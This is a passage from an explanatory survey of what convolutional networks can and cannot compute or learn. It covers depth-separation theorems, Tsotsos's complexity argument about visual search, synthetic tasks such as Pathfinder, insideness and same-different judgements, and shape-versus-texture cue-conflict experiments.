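A 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels, so 16 doublings are enough, or 32 layers of rectifiers, which is fewer layers than ResNet-50 has. But each doubling as described here uses n³ AND gates, about 126 trillion, so a network of polynomial size can still be impractical. Better algorithms need far fewer operations, but they tend to need more sequential steps.

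### Functions that need depth to be compact

Researchers have also looked for functions that a deep network can compute with few units but a shallow one cannot. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* (Cohen, Sharir and Shashua, 2015) studies convolutional arithmetic circuits, which have no rectifier and pool by multiplying values. Such a circuit computes M features of each of N patches, then alternates weighted sums with products. The deep version multiplies values from two positions at a time over log₂ N hidden layers, while the shallow version multiplies values from all N positions together in one hidden layer.

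A simple example shows where the difference comes from. Let aᵢ = 1 and bᵢ = 0 if patch i is light, and the reverse if it is dark. A deep circuit can easily compute

F = (a₁a₂ + b₁b₂) · (a₃a₄ + b₃b₄) · … · (a_{N−1}a_N + b_{N−1}b_N),

which is 1 if the two patches in every pair match and 0 otherwise. If one multiplies out the brackets, the result is a sum of 2^(N/2) products, and the obvious shallow circuit needs one channel for each.

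No shallow circuit can compute F with fewer than 2^(N/2) channels. The values of F form a table with a row for each colouring of the odd-numbered patches and a column for each colouring of the even-numbered ones. F is 1 only where the two colourings agree, so the table has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. None of its 2^(N/2) rows is a combination of the others, so its rank is 2^(N/2). Each channel of a shallow circuit multiplies a number that depends on the odd patches by one that depends on the even patches, so it adds at most 1 to the rank. A 32×32 image with one patch for each pixel has N = 1,024, so a shallow circuit would need 2⁵¹² channels, a number with 155 digits.

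Cohen and colleagues proved that if one draws the weights of a deep arithmetic circuit at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 a shallow circuit needs exponential size to compute the same function, or even to approximate it arbitrarily well. Earlier results had mostly shown only that some such functions exist.

The exponential gap is between two particular designs, however. An ordinary circuit can compute F in a few levels by checking all the pairs at once and passing the results to an AND gate, so the gap doesn't show that F is difficult for every network of small fixed depth.

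*Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions* (Cohen and Shashua, 2016) proves a weaker result for standard networks, which use rectifiers. With max-pooling, some settings of the deep network's weights give functions for which a shallow network needs exponentially many channels. Other settings give functions that a shallow network can compute with a single channel, and random weights have a positive probability of being among these. The proof of this second claim uses weights for which one input to each maximum is always larger than the other. The output then depends on only one patch, and this remains true after small changes to the weights. Cohen and Shashua argue that the functions needing depth become more common as the deep network gets more channels. They support this with simulations on inputs of eight patches but do not prove it.

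With average pooling, their networks are not universal, because there are functions they cannot compute or approximate with any number of channels. The last pooling step of the deep version adds a number from one half of the image to a number from the other half, so the scores satisfy the same equation as those of the four figures with parallel lines. Wider filters do not make the shallow version universal if they cover less than roughly half of the positions. ResNet-50 also ends with an average, but the theorem does not apply to it because its overlapping filters combine distant parts of the image before that step.

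Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017), in *Why and When Can Deep-but Not Shallow-Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, considered functions that are built up from local parts, such as

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₃(h₂₁(h₁₁(x₁, x₂), h₁₂(x₃, x₄)), h₂₂(h₁₃(x₅, x₆), h₁₄(x₇, x₈))).

Each part depends on only two values, although the whole depends on eight. To approximate a general function of n variables to within ε, a shallow network needs on the order of ε^(−n/m) units, where m measures how smooth the function is. A deep network with the same tree structure as f needs only about (n − 1) · ε^(−2/m). With n = 8, m = 1 and ε = 0.1, and leaving out constant factors, the deep network needs 700 units and the shallow one needs 100 million. The saving comes from the small number of inputs to each part and does not require the parts to share weights. It does require the target function to have this structure.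 An object made of parts that are made of smaller parts may well have it, but the theorem cannot establish that for photographs.

### Universality with few layers

In *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2023), Wang and Wu determined how deep a convolutional network must be to approximate every continuous function of its input, for one-dimensional inputs of 4d numbers and filters of width 2. If every layer halves the number of positions, log₂(4d) layers are enough.

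The proof uses a network that shrinks the grid without losing information. The rectifier r sets negative numbers to zero, so the network stores both r(x) and r(−x) and can recover x as r(x) − r(−x). Each time the number of positions halves, the number of channels doubles. By the second-last layer only two positions are left, but their channels still hold the entire input. The last convolutional layer can then imitate any network with one fully connected hidden layer, and such networks were already known to be universal if they are wide enough.

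With one layer fewer, each final feature depends on only one half of the input. The output is a weighted sum of these features, so whatever the weights, its worst-case error in approximating the product of the first number in each half is at least 1/8. Without shrinking, the required depth is proportional to d, because each layer of width-2 filters extends the receptive field by only one position.

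The universality proof relies on width and sets no bound on the number of channels in the last layer. Its network also copies the whole input into channels before doing anything else, which makes it a poor model of how trained classifiers work. But Wang and Wu also show that convolutional networks can pick out a few distant inputs with few weights. To select the fourth of eight numbers, the first layer keeps the second number in each pair, leaving numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8. The next layer does the same, leaving 4 and 8, and the last keeps the first of these. The binary digits of the position determine the filters, and each layer needs the same small number of weights however long the input is.

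From this they derive that the number of training examples needed to learn a suitably smooth function of a few inputs, which may lie at opposite ends of the image, grows only about as fast as (log d)². This counts against the common view that small filters make long-range relations inherently hard to learn. However, the theorem assumes the weights with the lowest regularised error (the training error plus a penalty on large weights), and it does not guarantee that ordinary training will find them.

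### Tsotsos's proof about visual search

John Tsotsos, a vision researcher at York University in Toronto, argued from the late 1980s that vision driven only by the image is intractable. His 1989 proof concerns visual matching, the task of finding a goal image somewhere within a test image. For each pixel p, let d(p) measure the difference between the two images and c(p) their correlation. The question is whether there is any set S of pixels for which

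Σ d(p) ≤ θ and Σ c(p) ≥ φ,

where both sums run over the pixels in S and θ and φ are given thresholds. In the unbounded, or bottom-up, version, nothing about the target may guide the choice of S. It may be any set of pixels, including one scattered all over the image.

This version is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and it is NP-complete if every problem in NP can also be translated into it in polynomial time. If any NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, they all do, and most computer scientists believe that none does. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to decide whether one can choose items with a total size of at most θ and a total value of at least φ. Turning each item into a pixel, with its size as d(p) and its value as c(p), gives an instance of visual matching with the same answer.

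Tsotsos also proved that knowledge of the task makes the search easy. If the program knows the target's size and shape, it can try the target at each position in turn, so the time grows linearly with the number of pixels. *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* (Tsotsos, 2017) illustrates the exponential case with the task of finding, in a sky full of stars, the subset that forms a hexagon.

Kube objected in 1991 that the knapsack problem has efficient solutions under certain conditions. The best known is dynamic programming, which tabulates the greatest value attainable for each total size and is slow only if the sizes are enormous. With 50,176 pixels and differences from 0 to 255, the total difference is at most about 12.8 million, so the table has roughly 640 billion entries. A computer can fill in a table that large, but it can't check every subset of the pixels, because the number of subsets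 has 15,105 digits. Tsotsos accepts these solutions as valid but replies that they rely on steps with no biological counterpart and that their running times do not resemble human performance. He admits that ruling out solutions on such grounds is a non-standard use of complexity theory. His reply may be reasonable for brains, but it doesn't help establish a limit on artificial networks.

For trained classifiers, the definition of "bottom-up" is a bigger problem than the knapsack algorithm. A convolutional network is bottom-up in the sense that it processes an image in one direction, from pixels to label. But its filters contain a great deal of knowledge about objects such as leopards and sofas, which the unbounded problem does not allow. A network that compares stored patterns with every position in the image is much closer to Tsotsos's task-directed search, which takes linear time.

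In the 2017 paper, Tsotsos argues that because people see well, the brain must be solving a different problem from the intractable one in the proof. He starts with a brute-force estimate of P² · 2ᴾ · 2ᴹ steps for P pixels and M types of feature, where 2ᴾ is the number of sets of pixels and 2ᴹ is the number of sets of features. Restricting the search to compact regions of all sizes replaces 2ᴾ with P^1.5, which is about 11 million for a 224×224 image. If only M′ features matter for the task, the estimate falls to 2^M′ · P^3.5. Convolutional networks also use this restriction to compact regions, as well as layers of decreasing resolution.

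He is cautious about deep learning. He writes that graphics processors have made it practical to process images of a useful size but have not made the general problem of vision tractable, and that classification is only a small part of what human vision does. Layers of decreasing resolution also create a problem, because a unit with a large receptive field receives signals from an object's surroundings as well as from the object. He proposes that the brain suppresses the signals from the surroundings in a second, top-down pass, which a standard convolutional classifier does not have.

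### The number of possible scenes

Yuille and Liu (2021), in *Deep Nets: What Have They Ever Done for Vision?*, make a different argument, based on counting. Scenes can be composed by choosing objects and arranging them, and the number of possible scenes grows exponentially with the number of objects. Even a single object can be partly hidden in exponentially many ways. With 1,000 kinds of object and ten places to put them, there are 10³⁰ combinations, while ImageNet's training set has 1.2 million photographs. Yuille and Liu conclude that no data set of realistic size can represent this variety, either for training or for testing, and they favour models that represent objects and their parts explicitly.

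The argument about testing is sound if the aim is to be sure of good performance on every scene. A random sample of 50,000 photographs estimates the average error on photographs from the same source to within about half a percentage point, however many photographs are possible, but it may contain no example of a rare combination, such as a sofa with a leopard-print cover.

The argument about training is weaker. A large number of combinations is a problem only for a classifier that has to learn each one separately. If a network has learned to recognise a chair regardless of what stands next to it, it can handle all the scenes in which only the neighbouring objects change. A bag of local features ignores how the features are arranged, so it can cope with many new arrangements but cannot tell some different figures apart. Whether a network generalises to new combinations therefore depends on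 the rule it has learned, which the number of scenes does not determine.

### Images of a single size

A class such as TC0 describes an infinite family of networks and does not rule out any task at one fixed image size. There are only finitely many 224×224 images in a given format, and some network of small depth, though perhaps enormous size, gives the right answer for all of them. The difference between constant depth and depth proportional to log n is also meaningless at a single size. The same 50-layer network for 224×224 images belongs to a constant-depth family if the designer keeps 50 layers for larger images, and to a logarithmic-depth family if the designer adds a few layers each time the image doubles in width.

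The conditional theorem contains no specific numbers for depth or size, so it does not prove that ResNet-50 itself cannot determine connectedness. That would require a numerical lower bound, such as a proof that no network with 50 layers and 26 million weights can do the task at that resolution.

It also requires a correct answer for every image, including mazes that wind through the whole grid. A network could fail on those and still be right about nearly every figure that occurs in practice. The worst case can be much harder than the usual case, as it is when training networks. Judd proved in 1988 that loading a shallow network is intractable in general, a result Tsotsos lists among those that resemble his own. Loading means deciding whether any weights make the network fit a given set of examples. Yet training routinely finds weights that fit large collections of photographs, because it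 does not have to succeed for every architecture and every set of examples.

Connectedness and parity have exact definitions, so mathematicians can prove theorems about them. Nobody has specified which grids of numbers count as pictures of leopards, except by collecting examples, so nobody can prove that recognizing leopards lies inside or outside TC0, or that it requires global shape.

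## Experiments with synthetic tasks that require global structure

Because connectedness has an exact definition, a program can draw any number of connected and unconnected figures and label them all correctly. Researchers can then train a network on these figures and test whether it learns to tell the two classes apart. They can also make every local cue equally common in both classes, so that only the global relation distinguishes them. This is hard to do with photographs, because a leopard's spots predict the label as well as its jaws and paws do.

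### Pathfinder

Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units*, adapted a task from experimental psychology that they call Pathfinder. Each image is 150×150 pixels and contains two long dashed curves, many short ones as distractors, and two dots. The network has to decide whether the dots lie on the same curve. Without the bends and the distractors, the two classes look like this:

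```
   same curve              different curves

●─  ─  ─  ─  ─●            ●─  ─  ─  ─  ─

 ─  ─  ─  ─  ─              ─  ─  ─  ─  ─●
```

Both drawings have two dotted ends and two bare ends, so a classifier that counts small patches cannot tell them apart. The program also starts the two long curves near each other. Otherwise, dots on different curves would tend to be further apart than dots on the same curve, and a network could use the distance as a shortcut.

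Pathfinder differs from Minsky and Papert's problem because its dashes never touch, so the network can't follow an unbroken line and has to determine which dashes continue one another.

Linsley and colleagues made three sets of a million images each and used 900,000 images from each set for training. The long curves had 6 dashes in one set, 9 in another and 14 in the third. They first tried small feedforward networks, which pass signals through their layers once, from input to output. Networks with one feature-extraction layer learned the 6-dash set but did no better than chance on the other two. All the networks with three such layers, except the one with the smallest filters, learned the 9-dash set. Only the five-layer network with the largest filters, 20×20 pixels, came close to solving the 14-dash set, and it learned slowly.

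They compared these with much larger networks and with their own recurrent network, the hGRU, which has a single recurrent layer.

| Network | Longest curves (14 dashes) | Parameters, as a multiple of the hGRU's |
|---|---|---|
| hGRU | solved | 1 |
| Feedforward, 1 to 5 layers | at best nearly solved | 1 to 10 |
| FCN | solved | 200 |
| U-Net | solved | over 350 |
| SegNet | solved | 400 |
| ResNet-152 | solved | nearly 1,000 |

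FCN, U-Net and SegNet are convolutional networks that label every pixel of an image. Here they have an added stage that gives a single answer. ResNets with 18 and 50 layers failed to solve the challenge.

The successes refute the claim that feedforward convolutional networks cannot represent or learn this task. The failures are harder to explain. Kreiman and Serre, in *Beyond the feedforward sweep*, suggest that longer curves require deeper networks because the receptive fields at the top must contain the whole path. That may be true of the small networks, but it doesn't explain the failure of ResNet-50, whose receptive field is more than three times as wide as these images. Depth alone doesn't explain it either, because the successful FCN and U-Net are built on VGG-16, which has far fewer layers. ResNet-50 was trained in five runs, each with four passes through the training images, so the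 result shows only that training did not find a solution in that many passes.

### How the recurrent network follows a curve

A recurrent network applies the same layer repeatedly, each time to its own previous output as well as to the image. In the hGRU, an ordinary convolutional layer first computes a map X of edges at different angles. The recurrent layer then updates an inner map H in two stages. If one leaves out the indices for position and channel, the first stage is

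A = tanh(X − C · (αH + μ)), with C = W ∗ (G · H).

W is a 15×15 filter that combines activity from neighbouring positions, G is a gate with values between 0 and 1, and tanh maps the result to between −1 and 1. In this stage, surrounding activity can suppress a unit. The term with μ subtracts a fixed share of the surrounding activity C, while the term with α subtracts more if the unit itself is already active.

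The second stage applies the same filter to A and lets neighbours strengthen one another:

B = tanh(κA + βD + ωAD), with D = W ∗ A.

A second gate then sets, at each position, how much of the old H to replace with B. Training determines all the weights, including α, μ, κ, β and ω. When trained on Pathfinder, the filters excited units in line with one another and inhibited those at right angles, much like the connections between neurons in the visual cortex.

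A 15×15 filter reaches seven positions in each direction, and each step applies it twice, so influence can travel about 14 positions per step. Consistent with this, the hGRU needed at least four steps for 6-dash curves, six for 9-dash curves and eight for 14-dash curves. Versions without the linear or the quadratic terms did worse, as did a standard recurrent layer.

Recurrence doesn't extend what networks can represent if the number of steps is fixed. As Kreiman and Serre explain, one can unroll a recurrent network into a feedforward one with an extra layer for each step and the same weights in every layer. The recurrent version has fewer weights to learn, and it can run for more steps on harder images. A feedforward network has a fixed number of layers, and the conditional limit on connectedness comes from that restriction.

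### Inside or outside a closed curve

In *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?* (2021), Villalobos, Štih and colleagues chose a task that they could prove practical networks are able to solve, given suitable weights. Each image contains one closed curve that never crosses or touches itself, and the network has to label every other pixel as inside or outside. More than 10⁴⁷ such curves are possible in a 32×32 image, so a network cannot memorise them all.

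One way to tell whether a pixel is inside a closed curve is to draw a horizontal ray from the pixel to the edge of the image and count how often it crosses the curve. If the number is odd, the pixel is inside. A ray may also run along the curve without crossing it, so the method counts only those curve pixels on the ray that have another curve pixel directly below them. A crossing adds one to the count. If the curve meets the ray and turns back, it adds two or nothing, so the parity stays the same. A feedforward network can do this for an N×N image with log₂ N layers of dilated convolutions (whose filters sample pixels at wider spacings) and two layers of 1×1 filters.

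Another method colours the region outside the curve, starting at the image border and spreading to neighbouring pixels, stopping wherever it meets the curve. A convolutional LSTM, a gated recurrent network, can do this with a single 3×3 filter if it runs for enough steps.

Villalobos and colleagues then trained networks on 42×42 images from two families of curves, Polar and Spiral, and kept a third family, Digs, for testing. They trained several thousand networks per data set to find good settings. A network built specifically for the ray method and a one-layer LSTM did much worse than the others, even on their training images. Both can solve the task with the right weights, so they failed because training did not find those weights.

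The dilated network, a two-layer LSTM and a U-Net got nearly every new curve right if it came from the same family as the training curves, but they failed on other families. Training on Polar and Spiral curves together did not reliably improve results on Digs. Some individual units of the dilated network responded to close parallel lines, and others responded to the space in the middle of a spiral. These features are useful for the training curves but are not a general method.

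A change in training was enough to make a recurrent network generalise. Villalobos and colleagues trained the two-layer LSTM on random curves in 18×18-pixel images, then ran it for more steps on the 42×42 images. It labelled every pixel correctly in at least 80 per cent of the images from each of the three families. When it was trained on random curves at full size, it did so for less than 40 per cent of the Spiral and Digs images. Training becomes difficult when the error signal has to pass back through many steps, and small images need fewer steps. The outputs after successive steps showed that the network coloured the outside of the curve from the border inwards.

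The LSTM's earlier failure was due to training, since the same architecture succeeded on smaller images. The study left open whether some change in training would also let feedforward networks succeed.

### Same or different

A network can follow a curve by applying the same local rule all along it, but to decide whether two shapes are identical, it has to compare parts of the image that may be anywhere. Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts*, call sameness a relational concept, one that applies only to two or more things. They contrast it with perceptual concepts such as "tree", which group things that look alike. Pigeons, ducklings and bees can learn to tell same from different.

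Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, tested nine networks on the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 problems that François Fleuret and colleagues published in 2011. Each problem involves classifying images of simple closed curves by a different rule. The rule in problem 1 is whether two shapes are identical, and in problem 9 it is whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two. The networks had two, four or six convolutional layers. Even the best of them did worse on problems about sameness than on problems about spatial relations. In problem 20, where one shape may be the mirror image of the other, the best network was still close to chance after a million training examples, while people needed about six on average.

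The 23 problems use different kinds of drawing, which might explain the difference. Ricci and colleagues therefore made a new set of images and asked two questions about the same images. Each image contains small square patterns of black and white pixels. One question is whether any two patterns are identical, and the other is whether the patterns lie side by side or one above the other. A four-layer network quickly learned to answer the spatial question in every condition. On the sameness question, its accuracy often stayed at chance for all 20 million training images, and more than half of the runs failed when the image was wider than 60 pixels.

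Larger patterns, by contrast, did not make the task harder. There are 65,536 possible patterns of 4×4 pixels and about 563 trillion of 7×7, so a network that memorised patterns would have had much more trouble with the larger ones. Ricci and colleagues suggest that the network learns "subtraction templates", filters that subtract one region of the image from another a fixed distance away. The network would need a separate template for each relative position of the two items, and a wider image allows more relative positions.

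This explanation fits the main results, with two qualifications. The researchers say that the number of arrangements grows exponentially with image size, but for two items it grows only with about the fourth power of the width, from roughly 10 million at 60 pixels to nearly a billion at 180. Final accuracy also fell when images contained more items, which the template explanation does not predict.

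The difficulty seems to lie largely in separating the two objects, since it disappeared when the researchers put each item in its own input channel. *SpatialSim* likewise notes that the problem is easier if two copies of a network each receive one shape. This is partly why Ricci and colleagues think networks may need attention and perceptual grouping, which bind features into separate objects. *Differential Involvement of EEG Oscillatory Components in Sameness versus Spatial-Relation Visual Reasoning* confirmed that sameness is harder than spatial relations for convolutional networks, and reported that people's brain activity also differs between the two kinds of task. It interprets this difference as a sign that sameness judgements involve recurrent processes such as working memory, although the brain signals are only indirect evidence for that.

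### Deeper networks and unfamiliar images

*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* reports that other researchers cited these experiments as evidence that feedforward networks cannot learn sameness at all. That claim was soon refuted. Christina Funke and Judy Borowski of the University of Tübingen raised accuracy on the SVRT sameness problems above 90 per cent by using 50 layers instead of six, the magazine Nautilus reported. *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* reports that ResNets exceed 99 per cent on problem 1, while the shallower AlexNet stays at chance. The skip connections of ResNets may not be the reason, because *Solving the same-different task with convolutional neural networks* (2021) found that they made only a marginal difference.

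These tests used new images of the same kind as the training images. Puebla and Bowers (2022) argued in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?* that such tests are inconclusive. They trained networks on SVRT problem 1 and then tested them on drawings in other styles. The networks still did well on irregular polygons, which resemble the training shapes, but often misclassified pairs of arrows or line figures. The problem remained when they trained on a wider range of styles and when they used a relation network, which is designed to compare objects. They concluded that current deep convolutional networks cannot learn the concept of sameness.

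Puebla and Bowers (2023), in *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory*, extended the tests to ResNet-50 and five newer designs with mechanisms such as attention to objects or an external memory. Some newer designs did better than ResNet-50 on the hardest styles, but none did well on all 14 image sets.

Researchers disagree about whether such results show that convolutional networks cannot learn the general concept. Puebla told Nautilus that they were very unlikely to solve the problem by themselves. Funke agreed that Puebla's networks had not learned the concept, but advised caution about claims that convolutional networks in general cannot learn it. Her caution seems right, since networks that fail to generalise after one kind of training might still do so after another.

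### Pretraining and meta-learning

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) tested how pretraining affects a network's ability to judge whether two objects are the same or different. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on 6,400 images of paired objects. Both networks stayed at chance when they started from random weights and were trained on closed "squiggles" like those in SVRT. Versions pretrained with CLIP on 400 million captioned images classified new pairs of squiggles almost perfectly.

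They then tested each network on kinds of objects that were not in this training data. The table gives the median percentage of correct answers over five runs for the CLIP versions.

| Network | Trained on | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Coloured shapes | Photographed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | squiggles | 97.7 | 82.9 | 86.9 | 82.0 |
| ResNet-50 | photographed objects | 50.1 | 59.3 | 93.4 | 97.3 |
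| ViT-B/16 | squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | photographed objects | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

After training on squiggles, ResNet-50 and the transformer both transferred to very different objects. The transformer lost almost no accuracy, except in one of its five runs, which did much worse. It also reached 80 to 90 per cent accuracy on realistic pictures of three-dimensional objects, in which two copies of an object could differ in rotation and lighting. ResNet-50 did not transfer reliably to those pictures. The transformer may have done better because it can compare any two patches in its first layers, or because of some other difference between the designs.

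Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, returned to small networks of the kind that had failed in 2018, without pretraining. They used ten sets of drawings, nine of them from Puebla and Bowers. With ordinary training, networks with two, four or six convolutional layers stayed near chance on most sets, even for new images of familiar kinds. The researchers then used the same images in a different way, known as meta-learning. Ordinary training looks for weights φ that minimise the total error Σ Lₜ(φ) over the tasks t. Meta-learning looks for starting weights θ that minimise

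Σ Lₜ(θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)),

which is the error after one small training step on each task. In practice, a copy of the network trains on four to ten labelled drawings and then has to classify three others. The procedure changes the starting weights so that this second test goes better. Features specific to the first few drawings rarely help with the others, which may be why the method favours a general rule.

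With six layers, the network became almost perfect on all ten sets. Gupta and colleagues then left one set at a time out of training and tested the network on it. Accuracy was about 95 per cent or higher on seven of the ten. It was lower on arrows, lines and scrambled figures, and lowest on lines, though still above chance. The earlier ResNets were at chance on lines, but the comparison is not quite fair if this network could first train on a few labelled drawings from the left-out set, as the method normally allows.

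The earlier failures of these small networks therefore came from how they were trained. By 2025, the claim that convolutional networks cannot learn sameness had lost most of its support, though small networks trained in the ordinary way from random weights still often failed to learn it. No network in these experiments learned sameness as efficiently as humans do. Tartaglini and colleagues point out that infants generalise it from fewer than ten examples.

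### From drawings to photographs

A network that fails on balanced drawings may still do well on photographs, where several cues usually point to the same answer. Linsley and colleagues note that convolutional networks detect contours in natural scenes about as well as people do, although many networks struggled with Pathfinder. Villalobos and colleagues also tested DeepLabv3+ and DEXTR, two of the best networks at the time for outlining objects in photographs. Neither learned a general rule for telling inside from outside, even after further training on closed curves. A network may be able to outline a cow without such a rule by using texture and familiar object shapes.

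Success on synthetic drawings doesn't necessarily carry over to networks trained on photographs. ResNet-152 solved Pathfinder after training on 900,000 drawings that could only be classified by following a curve. A ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet has the same architecture, but it may never have needed to follow a curve.

Experiments by Tartaglini and colleagues show that the training images strongly affect whether a model compares objects by shape. They trained the CLIP version of the transformer to compare coloured, textured shapes and then gave it pairs that matched in colour and texture but not in shape. It classified 89 per cent of these pairs as "same". When they trained it on the same shapes in plain grey, the figure was only 2 per cent.

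## Experiments with images whose shape and texture disagree

An ordinary photograph of an elephant has both the shape and the skin texture of an elephant, so a correct label does not show which one the network used. A cue-conflict image separates them by combining the shape of one class with the texture of another. Two research groups published experiments with such images in 2018, and much of the later debate is about how they made the images and counted the answers.

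### Silhouettes filled with another object's texture

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled the silhouettes of 40 objects, half of them animals and half artefacts, with textures from photographs of other objects and left the background plain. One image showed a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, and another showed a camel with zebra stripes. They gave the images to VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, and recorded the probability it assigned to each of its 1,000 labels.

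| Result for VGG-19 | 20 artefacts | 20 animals |
|---|---|---|
| Shape label among the top five | 7 | 1 |
| Texture label among the top five | 3 | 4 |
| Mean probability of the shape label | 17.9% | 1.75% |
| Mean probability of the texture label | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Shape label more probable than texture label | 14 | 3 |

The network's top answer matched the shape in 5 of the 40 images, the texture in 4, and neither in the other 31. For example, it classified an aeroplane with otter fur as a hatchet. Where one cue did better than the other, it was usually shape for artefacts and texture for animals.

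Baker and colleagues offer several explanations for this difference. One is that a sofa can have any pattern, so texture is a poor guide to sofas, whereas a leopard's coat is a better guide than its outline, as Khurshudov had argued. Another is that the network may not use overall shape for either group, and artefacts may simply have more distinctive pieces of contour, such as the claw of a hammer.

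### Glass figurines, outlines and scrambled silhouettes

A texture taken from another object might hide shape information that the network could otherwise use, so the researchers also tested objects without their normal surfaces. They showed VGG-19 and AlexNet photographs of 20 glass figurines, ten of animals and ten of artefacts. Neither network's top label was correct for any of them. The correct label was among VGG-19's top five for two figurines, a shark and a grand piano, and was never among AlexNet's. VGG-19 labelled a glass goose a web site and a glass polar bear a can opener. The researchers then tested VGG-19 on five more glass pianos, and it failed on all five.

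Glass has its own texture, however, and the networks often gave the labels "jug" and "goblet". Outline drawings avoid that problem, but the networks did no better on them. VGG-19's top five labels included the right one for two of 40 outlines, and AlexNet's for one, all of them drawings of man-made objects. VGG-19's top five included "envelope" for 19 of the drawings, probably because thin black lines on white resemble a photograph of an addressed envelope.

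VGG-19 did better when the 40 shapes from the first experiment were plain black silhouettes. The correct label was among its top five for 20 of them (13 artefacts and 7 animals), compared with 8 when the shapes had borrowed textures. Contours alone can therefore lead the network to the right label when no other cue conflicts with them. Colour still mattered, since the number fell to 9 for red silhouettes on white and to 7 for white ones on black. VGG-19 recognised a black silhouette of a cannon, for example, but labelled it a fire engine when it was red.

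The last experiment tested whether VGG-19 used the whole silhouette or only pieces of its edge. The researchers took six silhouettes that the network classified correctly, cut them up and rearranged the parts. The original label stayed among the network's top five for five of the six, while students who saw the scrambled figures for one second named only 23 per cent of them. The researchers then kept the overall shape of each silhouette but gave it a saw-toothed edge. VGG-19 failed on all six, while the students recognised 92 per cent.

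Baker and colleagues conclude from this that these networks use local shape and have no access to global shape. There is good evidence that they use local shape. The claim about global shape is too strong for six images, especially as the correct label was on average 2.26 times more probable for the intact silhouettes than for the scrambled ones, so the arrangement of the parts made some difference. The saw teeth also added a misleading local feature, which may be why the network often output labels for curly-haired dogs.

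The experiments tested two networks after standard training, so they show only that this training did not lead those networks to classify by global shape. The researchers suspect that different training could not produce a network that does, but they leave the question open.

### How style transfer makes a cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues first tested networks and people on 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, and on greyscale, silhouette and edge-drawing versions of them. Networks did much worse than people on the silhouettes and worse still on the edge drawings. But a network trained on photographs may fail on drawings merely because it wasn't trained on any. The researchers therefore wanted images that still looked roughly like photographs but whose shape and texture disagreed.

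They made them by style transfer, a method that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge published in 2016. It uses the features of a trained convolutional network. Let Fᵢ(p) be the strength of feature i at position p. To keep the shape of a cat, the method compares these values with those of the cat photograph position by position. To copy the texture of elephant skin, it compares a table of sums called the Gram matrix,

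Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢ(p) · Fⱼ(p),

which records how strongly features i and j occur together. Because the sum runs over all positions, it discards where they occur, much as global average pooling does. A program then changes the pixels of a new image step by step until its features are close to the cat's and its Gram matrices are close to those of the skin.

For one picture made this way, ResNet-50's top three answers were Indian elephant (63.9 per cent), indri (a kind of lemur, 26.4 per cent) and black swan (9.6 per cent), none of which is a cat.

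The method defines shape and texture by a network's features, and these definitions may not match what people see. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing how well networks recognized each class in different kinds of image. Performance on the shapes in the style-transfer images correlated with performance on edge drawings, but barely with performance on silhouettes. Performance on the textures was also related to performance on pure shape images. The "shape" in the style-transfer images therefore seems to be largely local shape, and the "texture" seems to retain some shape.

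### The 1,280 images and the scoring rule

The experiment used 16 everyday classes: five kinds of animal (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and aeroplane) and six other objects (chair, oven, knife, bottle, clock and keyboard). Each class had ten object photographs and three textures. The animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur, while those for man-made objects were often pictures of many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. All four networks in the study had classified every source picture correctly. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images, five for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape and texture. The analysis excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same class, leaving 1,200.

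Ten people saw all the images in a dark cabin. Each trial lasted 2.2 seconds:

1. A square appeared for 300 milliseconds to direct the person's gaze.
2. The image appeared for 200 milliseconds.
3. A noise pattern replaced it for 200 milliseconds, to limit feedback in the visual system and make the comparison with feedforward networks fairer.
4. A grid of 16 icons appeared for 1,500 milliseconds, and the person clicked on one.

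The researchers did not mention shape or texture in the instructions, and they told participants that there was no right or wrong answer. They gave the networks the same images and translated the networks' 1,000 labels into the 16 classes, so that "tabby cat", for example, counted as "cat".

The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues. If nₛ answers match the shape and nₜ match the texture, then

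shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ).

If a network gives the shape class for 240 of the 1,200 images, the texture class for 720 and some other class for the remaining 240, its shape bias is 240 / (240 + 720), or 25 per cent. The calculation leaves out the 240 answers that match neither shape nor texture.

| | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
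| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The researchers found a similar preference for texture in deeper, wider and more compact networks, and in a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a large photograph collection, instead of ImageNet. However, ResNet-50 came to prefer shape after training on pictures with altered textures, so the preference did depend on the training images.

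### What the ratio leaves out

A ratio can be the same for a network that recognises almost everything and one that recognises almost nothing. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one network gives the shape class for 8 per cent of the images and the texture class for 2 per cent, while another does so for 80 and 20 per cent:

8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8 and 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8.

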